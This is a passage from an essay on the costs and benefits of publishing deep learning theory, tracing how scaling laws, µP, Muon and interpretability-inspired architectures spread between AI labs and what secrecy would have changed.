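The cases differ in how many groups could find the result, what they needed to use it, and what defenders could do in the meantime:

| Case | Rival discoverers | Scarce materials | Ease of checking | Defence prepared during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite figure, 1940 | A few national programmes | Uranium and very pure graphite | Hard, because impurities distort the result | None, but the Allies kept working on their own reactor |
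| Public-key cryptography, 1970s | GCHQ and a few academics | None | Easy | None needed, as the method itself protects messages |
| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | At least two companies | Very capable AI models | Easy for a complete attack, harder for a speed-up | Yes, by installing new standards |
| H5N1, 2011–12 | Two known teams | Virus samples and secure laboratories | Slow, with animal tests | New review rules, but no vaccine |
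| GPT-2, 2019 | Several groups | About $50,000 of computing | Easy | Partly, through detectors |
| A law of training | Frontier labs and many academics | Computing power, which the labs have | Proofs may be quick to check, savings need training runs | Rarely |

Secrecy was more useful in the fission and flu cases because anyone who learned the secret still had to obtain scarce materials. Scarcity offers much less protection for training theory, since the labs already have the computing power needed to apply it.

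The number of rivals matters even more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group working on a problem has a 2% chance of solving it in any month. With two groups, there is about a 62% chance that neither solves it within a year. With twenty, the chance that none does is under 1%. A theorist working on an unfashionable question may therefore be able to delay a result for years by withholding it, while someone working on learning rates for language models probably can't. Capable AI models shorten these delays by raising each group's chance of success.

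The case for secrecy is stronger when results are hard to check. Bothe could not reliably tell whether the problem with his measurement was his sample or graphite itself, and a trusted measurement from Columbia might have settled the question. Frontier labs with more ideas than they can test are in a similar position, so the evidence that a law works may be more sensitive than the law itself.

The clearest reason to delay publication, as the defence column shows, is to allow time to prepare a specific defence. IBM strengthened its cipher while the attack was secret, and organisations are replacing vulnerable encryption now. In both cases, the people who knew the secret also knew what defence was needed. A theorist could have a comparable reason if, say, a safety team needed four months to build a monitor based on the result before labs started training in the new way. Without such a task,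 the main effect of a delay would probably be to allow time for discussion, as it was with the flu papers.

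## The publication record of scaling laws, 2017 to 2026

Scaling laws are a closer comparison for deep learning theory than fission or bird flu research, because they are laws of training. A scaling law helps a developer decide how to spend a training budget, and it lets people outside the company estimate how much a larger budget would improve a model. Companies published these laws for several years, corrected them in public, and then mostly kept new ones to themselves.

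### Baidu's measurements

Theorists had long expected a model's error to fall as a power of the amount of training data:

error = a × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, a is a constant for the task, and β is a negative exponent that sets how steeply the error falls. Most theoretical work predicted that β would be −0.5 or −1. Hestness, Narang and colleagues tested this at the Chinese search company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained leading models for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of data that roughly doubled in size at each step, and looked for the best model size for each subset. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time.

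The errors did follow power laws, but β lay between −0.07 and −0.35, and no theory explained why. The difference matters a great deal to anyone paying for data:

| Exponent β | Source | Error left after doubling the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Theory | 71% | 4 times |
| −0.35 | Steepest measured | 78% | 7 times |
| −0.128 | Translation | 92% | 225 times |
| −0.07 | Flattest measured | 95% | 20,000 times |

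In Baidu's tests, better designs and optimisers lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. If that is true in general, the theory Murfet hopes will steepen the curve would have to do something that none of those improvements could.

Hestness and colleagues presented these curves as a planning tool that a company could use to spot a faulty training run, decide whether to collect more data, or work out what computers to build. From December 2017, anyone could read that larger datasets and models would bring predictable gains in four fields.

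### OpenAI's formulas

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concentrated on transformers and added computing power to the picture. Working mainly at OpenAI, they trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They fitted one formula for each thing that might hold a model back:

loss = (8.8 × 10^13 / N)^0.076 for a model with N parameters and plenty of data

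loss = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095 for a large model with only D tokens of data

loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050 for a compute budget C, divided in the best way

The unit of C is the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day. The exponents are small, so progress is steady but expensive:

| What grows | Loss after doubling it | Loss after a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 95% | 84% |
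| Data | 94% | 80% |
| Compute | 97% | 89% |

The first formula gives a loss of about 2.30 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and, given enough data, 1.62 for a model a hundred times larger. These losses mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 10% and 20%, respectively. Anyone with a calculator could therefore predict a model's loss before it was built.

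The most useful part for a developer was the advice on how to divide compute between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so with fixed compute, a larger model must train on less data. Kaplan and colleagues found that as compute C increases, the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of data as only C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about five times larger and trains on about twice the data. They also advised stopping training early. Researchers usually trained until the loss was close to its final value, perhaps 2% above it. A larger model stopped at 10% above its own final value would reach the same loss with 65% less compute.

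The paper contains the constants, the fitting methods and a page of caveats, but no discussion of whether publishing them was wise. OpenAI had finished its cautious staged release of GPT-2 less than three months earlier. The acknowledgements list Christiano and Ajeya Cotra among those who discussed the work and commented on drafts, so some people concerned about AI risk knew of it before it came out.

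The team had no solid theory behind any of the laws, so they couldn't say when to trust them. Theorists have since published work on this problem. For example, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) relates the power law to two measurable properties of ordinary text. It also cites earlier work showing that careful selection of training data can improve on power-law scaling, which supports Murfet's view that a theory of scaling laws could improve capabilities.

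### DeepMind's correction

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that OpenAI's recipe made models too large and gave them too little data. Their paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, writes the loss as a sum:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

No model can get a loss below E, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the two ways to waste compute under such a law. A model that is too small for its data can't represent the additional patterns in more data, while a model that is too large doesn't have enough data to train all its parameters properly.

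The best split of compute between model size (N) and data (D) is the point where shifting a little from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) recounts that DeepMind used the same approximation for compute, 6 × N × D. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. If α and β are equal, N and D should both grow as the square root of compute. The fitted values were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, close enough for DeepMind to recommend increasing N and D at the same rate. With a hundred times the compute, the model would be 29 times larger and the data 3.5 times larger under OpenAI's recipe, while both would be ten times larger under DeepMind's.

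DeepMind tested its rule by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute as its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. DeepMind's fitted formula, with E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, shows where the improvement came from. The last row applies OpenAI's 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's budget:

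| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
| OpenAI's recipe | about 490 billion | about 200 billion | 0.04 | 0.28 | 2.01 |

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the error. The OpenAI team had trained most of its models for a fixed 250,000 steps, with a learning rate that reached zero only at the end. To estimate what a shorter run would achieve, they used the loss partway through a long one, when the learning rate was still high. A run planned to end at that point would have reached a lower loss. The error mattered most at small budgets, where it favoured smaller models trained for longer, so the best model size seemed to rise more steeply with budget than it did.

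That explanation was probably wrong, or at least incomplete. Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result in 2024 and found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little. They traced the discrepancy to a warmup that was too long for small models, last-layer computation that OpenAI hadn't counted, and optimiser settings that nobody had tuned for each model size. Outsiders could find these details of training dynamics because both companies had described their methods.

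The 2020 paper also contained warning signs. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their recipe added data so slowly that, at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, it predicted a lower loss than their own data formula allowed. They concluded that the laws must break down by that scale. They also mentioned that Hestness and colleagues had found the opposite, that data needed to grow faster than model size.

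DeepMind's correction was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. DeepMind trained more than 400 models to find this ratio, and a competitor could apply it after reading the abstract. The competitor also saved money every time it used the resulting model, because producing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion for a model of Chinchilla's size and 560 billion for one of Gopher's. Academics also benefited, since they could adapt the formula to new problems, such as training on speech or repeatedly on the same text.

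This result was a poor candidate for open publication if judged by the days it would save in developing a safeguard. Labs could use it immediately to train better models for the same money, while its main use for safety was to make forecasts more accurate. Rivals might not have found the mistake soon on their own. In the two years since OpenAI's paper, several companies had trained very large models on too little data, although a few medium-sized runs with more data would have revealed the problem.

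### What closed labs withheld and DeepSeek published

A year later, OpenAI used a scaling law on its most important model and published little more than the fact that it had worked. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted

loss = a × C^b + c

to small models, some of which used 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. It made its prediction shortly after the main run began, using no results from that run, and the prediction proved highly accurate.

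An invented example shows how small runs can predict the loss of much larger ones. Suppose three runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and reach losses of 1.50, 1.30 and 1.14. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, so each drop is 0.8 times the one before. If the pattern continues, the loss will be 1.01 at 1,000 units and 0.91 at 10,000. All the drops after the first run add up to 0.20/(1 − 0.8) = 1.00, so the floor, c, is 1.50 − 1.00 = 0.50. Real measurements are noisier, and the pattern holds only if the company changes its training methods consistently as models grow. OpenAI said it had spent much of the GPT-4 project making its methods predictable in this sense.

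The report withheld the model's size, training compute, data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Readers therefore learned that the technique worked at the largest scale but not how to repeat it. Competitors could still be more confident that a careful extrapolation of their own would work.

Closed companies now also withhold evidence on how fast they are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an unusually open arrangement, in which Anthropic gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind them, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say when a finding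 depended on something it couldn't show. Because the evidence was shared privately and the public received only a summary, readers have to trust METR's judgement.

Developers that release their models' weights have published much more. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published its own scaling laws in its first language-model paper in January 2024, including formulas for the best learning rate and batch size at a given compute budget. It found that the better the data, the more of the compute budget should go to a larger model rather than to more data. That December, its report on DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of parameters (671 billion, of which the model uses 37 billion for any one token), the amount of training data (14.8 trillion tokens) and the computing time. A lab that keeps a scaling law secret can therefore lose its advantage when an open competitor measures the same law and publishes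 it with an explanation of how to use it.

### OpenAI's loss figures in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code. A base model has finished its main training on text but has not yet been taught to be an assistant. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token.

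Pachocki linked the values to abilities that appeared at about the same level. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists them:

| Log-perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | What Pachocki linked to it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics |
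| About 0.76 | 47% | Solving long-standing open problems one after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (not yet reached) | About 50% | New abilities that nobody yet has tests for |

The differences in the second column look small, but they apply to every token, and GPT-3.5 already predicted the easy tokens well. Pachocki also warned that nobody knows the floor for such text. Near it, a very small improvement might bring a large jump in ability.

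Pachocki accepted the competitive disadvantage of publishing the figures because he wanted to give companies something to agree on. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in September for companies to slow down together, which left open how they would measure their speed. Pachocki proposed that they adopt common limits based on loss and other measures. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone, such as a new generation of tools for monitoring a model's written reasoning.

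The first reply came twelve days later from Jared Kaplan, one of the leaders of OpenAI's 2020 work and now Anthropic's chief science officer. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) included Anthropic's own loss curve. Kaplan supports shared measures but doubts that loss is enough by itself, partly because it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports Kaplan's observation that large-scale reinforcement learning produced big gains in ability with almost no change in loss.

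### How to read the acceleration

Cotra and Denain calculated the sevenfold acceleration with their colleague Tom Cunningham by fitting two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. A fall from 0.91, GPT-4's figure, to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one at the later rate.

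According to Techkoll, METR puts the multiple at roughly four to ten, depending on how one draws the lines. METR also found no matching break in two broader measures of ability, its own index and one from Epoch AI. To explain this, three METR researchers hypothesize that models got better at using extra output, for example by reasoning at greater length, which could have raised scores in the years when loss hardly moved. The loss of Anthropic's models also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then.

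In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation for OpenAI's curve, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then caught up. OpenAI's president had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the company fixed its problems, applied the improvements it had saved up, and used computing power it already had. The numbers fit this reasonably well. A single line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to 0.76 in November 2026 falls by about 0.04 a year, which is twice the earlier rate but only about a quarter of the later one. Don't Worry About the Vase also notes that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

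If the catch-up explanation is right, the recent rate is a poor guide to 2027, since a company can catch up only once. There may also have been a real acceleration. Separating the two would require knowing how much compute each model used, but OpenAI plotted the figures only against dates. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. That chart would show how much of the gain came from better methods, which would make it far more useful to a competitor. OpenAI published its results but not its methods, whereas in 2020 it had published both.

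### Whether the 2020 paper sped up the race

By OpenAI's own fitted formulas, its advice on early stopping reduced the compute needed to reach a given loss by 65%, an efficiency gain of 2.9 times. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as assumed earlier, that equals five and a half months of progress for a lab that learned of the advice from OpenAI and followed it. This is an upper estimate, because it relies on those formulas and because the rest of the recipe pushed labs towards models that were too large.

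The general form of the law would have been public even if OpenAI had kept its results private. Baidu had published the basic pattern two years before Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI did. Kaplan and colleagues also cite a 2019 paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues that fitted a similar formula to model size and data across several tasks. The advice on dividing compute might have taken another year or so to appear, though that is a guess.

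It is harder to explain why Baidu's 2017 paper didn't start a race, since it had the same message about scale and was free to read. One reason is probably that it tested older designs. Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers kept improving on later parts of a passage, where older networks fell behind, so scaling up became a better investment once transformers existed. Another reason is that a chart persuades fewer people than a working product. The idea may also have spread more through researchers changing jobs than through papers. Amodei, who guided OpenAI's scaling project, had been the lead author of a Baidu paper on speech recognition that the 2017 paper cites as an earlier sign of a power law.

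The paper's effect on investment is difficult to separate from that of GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI published four months later. Investors and executives could try GPT-3 or read what it wrote, and few would have needed the scaling law's exponents. The GPT-3 paper also disclosed the model's size, its training data and how its loss fell with compute, so hiding the scaling law would have meant withholding much of that paper as well.

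The effect on rival labs is easier to see in the models they built. By the end of 2021, AI21 Labs had trained a model with 178 billion parameters, DeepMind one with 280 billion (Gopher), and Microsoft and Nvidia one with 530 billion. The largest was three times the size of the smallest, but the labs trained all three on around 300 billion tokens, about the same as GPT-3. Labs would make this choice if they had accepted OpenAI's advice to put compute into size, or if they had simply copied GPT-3. Either way, publication encouraged them to build large models and led them to waste part of their compute until DeepMind published the correction.

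This evidence suggests that the 2020 paper sped up rivals by a few months at most, and that GPT-3 sped them up more. The 2022 correction may have helped them more than the 2020 paper did, because by then they had the money and chips to act on it immediately.

### What forecasters and regulators gained

The laws let outsiders relate a model's inputs to its performance, and regulators have relied on this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Anyone can estimate the number of operations as 6 × N × D if the model's parameter count (N) and number of training tokens (D) are public. The estimate is about 6 × 10^23 for Chinchilla and about 3 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3, counting only the parameters it uses for each token, so both fall below the threshold. The same calculation is impossible for GPT-4 because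 OpenAI never published either number. Secrecy about size and data therefore makes the estimate less useful for checking the models that regulators worry about most.

A compute threshold also becomes more lenient as methods improve. If efficiency triples every year, a model trained at the limit after two years would match one trained with nine times as much compute today. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted by the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thinks loss is a better basis for limits than compute for this reason, though not necessarily the right basis. A limit on loss would cover gains from better methods as well as from more chips.

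Researchers have been better at forecasting a model's loss than at forecasting what it can do at that loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in loss might hide sudden changes in ability. The 2026 figures support this warning, since Pachocki could match abilities to levels of loss only after the models had shown them. A safety team that knows next year's model will reach a loss of 0.70 knows roughly how long it has to prepare, but not which dangerous abilities to test for.

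Loss is also awkward to compare between companies, because each divides text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models have the same total loss of 800 on the same passage. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, their losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by the number of characters instead removes this problem, but the companies would still have to use the same passage, and it would have to be one that none of them had trained on. An outside auditor could keep such a passage secret and measure every company's models on it. The companies would have to give the auditor access to their base models, but they wouldn't need to reveal how they had trained them.

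## Theory results traced into large models

Most of the scaling-law papers came from companies that were training large models themselves, so the papers' history is weak evidence of how much such companies use outside theory. Better evidence comes from checking whether individual theoretical results were used in the models that companies later built.

### Maximal update parameterization

The clearest case is the maximal update parameterization, or µP. Tuning a large model is too expensive, so engineers tune a small one and hope the settings carry over, but with an ordinary network they often don't. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, trained simple image classifiers with hidden layers between 256 and 8,192 units wide. The best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten over that range, and the widest network either performed very badly or diverged when trained at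 the narrowest one's best rate.

Their simplest example explains why. Take a network with one input x, a layer of n hidden units and one output. Call the input weights U and the output weights V. The output is x times V·U, the sum over all units of the two weights multiplied together. In the ordinary scheme, each weight in U starts at a size of about 1 and each weight in V at about 1/√n, which keeps the first output moderate at any width. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 1 then adds θU to V and θV to U, where θ is a number that depends on the training example and the error. The new output is

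x × (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V)

U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. A single step therefore changes the output by about θn, and an engineer has to lower the learning rate as the network gets wider. But if the whole network uses a rate of 1/n, the output weights train properly, while training the input weights changes the output by only θ/n, which is almost nothing in a wide network. In a language model, these input weights are the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words.

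µP starts V smaller, at about 1/n, and gives each layer its own rate: 1/n for V and n for U. With x = 1 and θ = 0.1, the first step changes the output by these amounts, written as the part due to the output weights plus the part due to the input weights:

| Width n | Ordinary scheme, rate 1 | Ordinary scheme, rate 1/n | µP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 + 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.001 | 0.1 + 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.00001 | 0.1 + 0.1 |

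The engineer still chooses one overall learning rate, and µP multiplies it by a known power of the width for each layer. Both layers then learn at the same speed at every width, so the best overall rate stays nearly the same. The rules for Adam differ but follow the same logic. With Adam, for example, a model 16 times wider gets a learning rate 16 times lower for its hidden weights.

Yang and colleagues tested this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. They searched at random for good settings on a model 256 units wide, with about 40 million parameters, and copied the best ones to the full model, which was 4,096 units wide. The search used 7% as much compute as the main training run. The new model beat OpenAI's published results for the 6.7-billion version and was comparable to the 13-billion version. Its loss on held-out text was 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a copy trained with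 GPT-3's original settings.

The paper acknowledges two flaws in the comparison. The copy mistakenly used a different type of attention, and the new model had to run at higher numerical precision because its training kept diverging at lower precision. The new model also did worse on some tests. When the prompt included several worked examples, it correctly predicted the last word of a passage 74.7% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the copy.

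If the new model performed like one with twice as many parameters trained on the same data, µP gave about a twofold gain in compute efficiency. At the tenfold annual growth assumed earlier, that equals 3.6 months of growth. The true figure is probably lower, because much of the apparent gain may have come from replacing poor settings. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall et al., 2025) found that changing only the learning rate in GPT-3's published recipe could make a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Anyone can find better settings by trial and error at that size, but finding them at 6.7 billion parameters requires a way to transfer settings from smaller models.

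Theory came first here. Yang and Hu had derived µP by asking which ways of scaling a network would still let it learn new features as its width went to infinity, and *Tensor Programs V* presents itself as the first major practical benefit of that series of papers. Five people at Microsoft and five at OpenAI, including Pachocki, wrote the paper. OpenAI therefore already had the result, and publishing it could only speed up other companies.

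The researchers regarded faster progress as a benefit. Microsoft wrote in its announcement, *µTransfer*, that the technique could accelerate research on GPT-3 and possibly larger successors, and released a free software package with it. In slides for a talk on the paper, Yang compared large models to the Manhattan Project and the space programme, where each test was so expensive that scientists had to do the theoretical calculations first.

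Other developers did adopt µP. *Straight to Zero* (2025) cited three examples from 2023 and 2024, including Cerebras-GPT, a family of open models from the chip company Cerebras. Joel Hestness, who had led Baidu's scaling study, was an author of Cerebras-GPT. *u-μP* (2024) combined µP with a technique for training at low numerical precision, which had caused trouble in the GPT-3 test. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) described µP as widely used in language-model pretraining and extended it to models that generate images.

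GPT-4 may be another example. The *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published a year after the µP paper, says OpenAI wanted predictable methods because it could not tune such a large model extensively. µP would meet that need, and OpenAI had helped test it, but the report doesn't name the methods, and other techniques would also fit.

Later studies found limits. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that an independent test confirmed that settings transfer but found that success depends on details of the architecture. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites evidence that µP helps mainly early in training unless engineers also adjust weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step.

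The theory also doesn't explain why the method works so well at practical sizes. It predicts that the best settings stop changing as width goes to infinity, but *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) points out that it doesn't predict how quickly. For the method to work with a model 256 units wide, that model must have the same best settings as the full model, even though its loss is still far worse. Yang and colleagues left this as an open question.

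A lab could also manage without µP. Wen and colleagues describe fitting power laws to the best settings of smaller runs as common practice for large models, and DeepSeek published such formulas in 2024. One alignment researcher argues that people could have found µP's rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. The same researcher asked engineers about academic theories of training and was told the theories had not been useful for large language models. That view is too pessimistic about µP, which has documented users. But because a substitute exists, other labs would probably have spent somewhat more on tuning and built much the same models if µP had stayed private.

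### Muon

Muon, an optimiser (a rule for turning gradients into weight changes), began outside the large labs. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024, *Muon*) released it as a web post and a code repository. Their first evidence came from public contests to train small models as fast as possible. They used it to cut the record for training an image classifier to 94% accuracy from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on one type of chip, and to improve the speed record for matching the smallest GPT-2 by a factor of 1.35.

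Adam adjusts each weight separately. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, which stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. An ordinary update is strong in some of these directions and weak in others. Muon keeps the directions but makes the strengths nearly equal. In the version that *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) describes, each strength s goes five times through the formula

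s → 3.4445 s − 4.7750 s³ + 2.0315 s⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34, then 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A strength of 0.5 ends at 0.77, so the ratio between the two falls from 5:1 to close to 1:1. A computer can apply the formula to the whole matrix by repeated multiplication, which suits AI chips, without working out the directions.

In the theory behind this, the steepest step depends on how the size of a step is measured. Gradient descent takes the step that lowers the loss most for a given overall size of change in the weights. Muon approximately takes the best step under a limit on the spectral norm, the largest factor by which the update can stretch any input. Suppose the gradient has strengths of 0.5 and 0.1 in two directions and the limit is 1. The best step moves by 1 in both directions and lowers the loss by about 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. An ordinary gradient step scaled to the same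 limit moves by 1 and 0.2, and lowers the loss by about 0.5 + 0.02 = 0.52.

It is hard to say whether the theory led to Muon or came after it. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) cites papers from 2015 that proposed spectral descent for deep learning, so a version of the idea was public nine years before Muon. Li and Hong (2025), in *A Note on the Convergence of Muon*, credit the spectral-norm account to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who are also among Muon's authors. The theory and the optimiser therefore came from overlapping groups in the same year, and the speed contests provided the evidence that the combination worked.

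Most of the detailed explanation of Muon came after companies had started using it. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) lists work from 2025 that interprets Muon as limiting the spectral norm of the weights themselves, or relates its advantage to the structure of the loss landscape. Simon and colleagues still list the success of Adam and Muon over simpler methods as an open problem. On balance, theory suggested a promising kind of update but couldn't have predicted how well it would work in a large language model.

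Moonshot, a Chinese company, adopted Muon within months. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (February 2025), Liu, Su and colleagues reported that Muon needed weight decay and an adjustment to the size of its updates before it worked in larger models. They trained Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. Jianlin Su (苏剑林, 2025) wrote in *Muon Sequel* that training with Muon was nearly twice as efficient as with Adam in Moonshot's own setup. According to toothacher17, a former employee, Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, entirely with Muon.

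Other developers needed more than the published formula to repeat this. *Dion3* (2026) attributes Moonshot's success partly to luck, because the software of the time happened to store weights in a way that suited Muon, and later versions stopped doing so. Kimi K2 also consists mostly of many small matrices, which keeps Muon's extra computation small. Moonshot also had to shrink the weights that produce attention scores to stop some of those scores from growing out of control. When the developers of *Motif 3* (2026) tried this rule in preliminary experiments, it pushed some of their model's weights towards zero, so they had to modify it.

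Even so, more developers adopted Muon. NVIDIA has added support for it to its training software and names GLM-5 as another model trained with it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses Muon for most of the model, citing faster and more stable training, and keeps AdamW, a standard version of Adam with weight decay, for a few parts such as the word embeddings. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon separately to each attention head, one of the parallel units that determine which earlier words matter, and notes that this also worked better for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Chinese developers evidently improved the method by reading each other's reports.

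In controlled tests, Wen and colleagues found a smaller gain than Moonshot had. They compared Muon with AdamW and nine other optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, tuning each separately. The speedup from matrix-based methods such as Muon fell from 1.4 times for the smallest model to 1.1 times for the largest. They extrapolated that Muon would do worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. They argue that many claims of a twofold speedup came from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW, and note that Moonshot had tested only one ratio of data to model size.

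On the assumption of tenfold growth, the measured speedups would be worth very different amounts of time to a lab that had nothing comparable:

| Speedup over AdamW | Where the figure comes from | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | 15 days |
| 1.4 times | Wen and colleagues, 0.1 billion parameters | 1.8 months |
| 2 times | Moonshot's own tests | 3.6 months |

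Several later studies dispute the decline. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* found that Muon needed 48% to 52% of AdamW's compute, with slightly better results in larger models. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that the gains persist when researchers transfer settings between model sizes correctly. One way to do this is µP, which *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had already used to set up Muon for a large language model. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026), Khona, Vavre and colleagues at NVIDIA trained models with several billion parameters on trillions of tokens, and Muon consistently beat AdamW.

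These studies make it unlikely that Muon generally loses to AdamW at 7 billion parameters, especially since several developers have chosen it for much larger models. But its advantage depends on whether one measures training steps or time. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-type models with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon had the lower loss after the same number of steps at every size, but AdamW reached intermediate losses in less time because each Muon step took longer. Engineers are shortening Muon's steps. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, for example, describes a replacement for Muon's slowest routine that is up to twice as fast.

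The advantage may also disappear after pretraining. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that once models had seen enough data, those pretrained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with Muon. Larger models reached this point with less data per parameter. They argue that fine-tuning disturbs the scores a model gives to possible next words, and that the right word remains the top choice if its lead over the other scores is large relative to their spread. With a lot of data, AdamW produces a larger relative lead than Muon. They proved a related result for a simple model of memory, but only for a single update.

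The gain from publishing Muon is smaller than a comparison with AdamW suggests, because Moonshot could have tried Kron or SOAP if Jordan and colleagues had kept Muon private. Wen and colleagues found that all the matrix-based optimisers they tested were about 1.3 times faster than AdamW in models below 520 million parameters, and that Kron and SOAP beat Muon when there was a lot of data for the size of the model. Kron and SOAP use more memory or computation, so Muon might still have saved some time, but probably much less than the 3.6 months in the table.

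Publication had a clearer effect on competition between companies. The developers known to use Muon in large models mostly release their weights, and many are Chinese companies some months behind the American leaders. If the leaders already had an equally good optimiser, Muon helped the followers catch up without improving the most capable models. Otherwise, the leaders could also have adopted Muon from the public web post.

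### From induction heads to new architectures

The language-model design Hungry Hungry Hippos, or H3, is a more worrying example for safety researchers because interpretability research inspired it. A group based mainly at Stanford released H3 in December 2022 and cited Anthropic's study of induction heads from earlier that year. A later design, Hyena, built on H3 and cited the same study.

Both designs try to avoid the heavy computation that attention requires. Attention is the mechanism transformers use to compare each word with the others, and it needs about n² comparisons for n words. H3 relies mainly on a state space model, which carries information forward in a running summary and needs about n × log n operations. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 100 times fewer for 1,000 words and about 6,000 times fewer for 100,000 words. But the summary can lose details that the model needs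 to continue an earlier pattern. Anthropic's study showed how transformers continue such patterns and why this matters, which gave the designers a specific ability to aim for.

One alignment researcher argued in 2023 that much good interpretability work should not be published. Another replied that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but that none of those advances had lasted once models grew. Most attempts to build extra structure into networks fail this way. Besides attention, the few exceptions the second researcher could think of were skip connections (which let information bypass a layer), better ways of encoding word order, and a method of keeping signals at a steady size.

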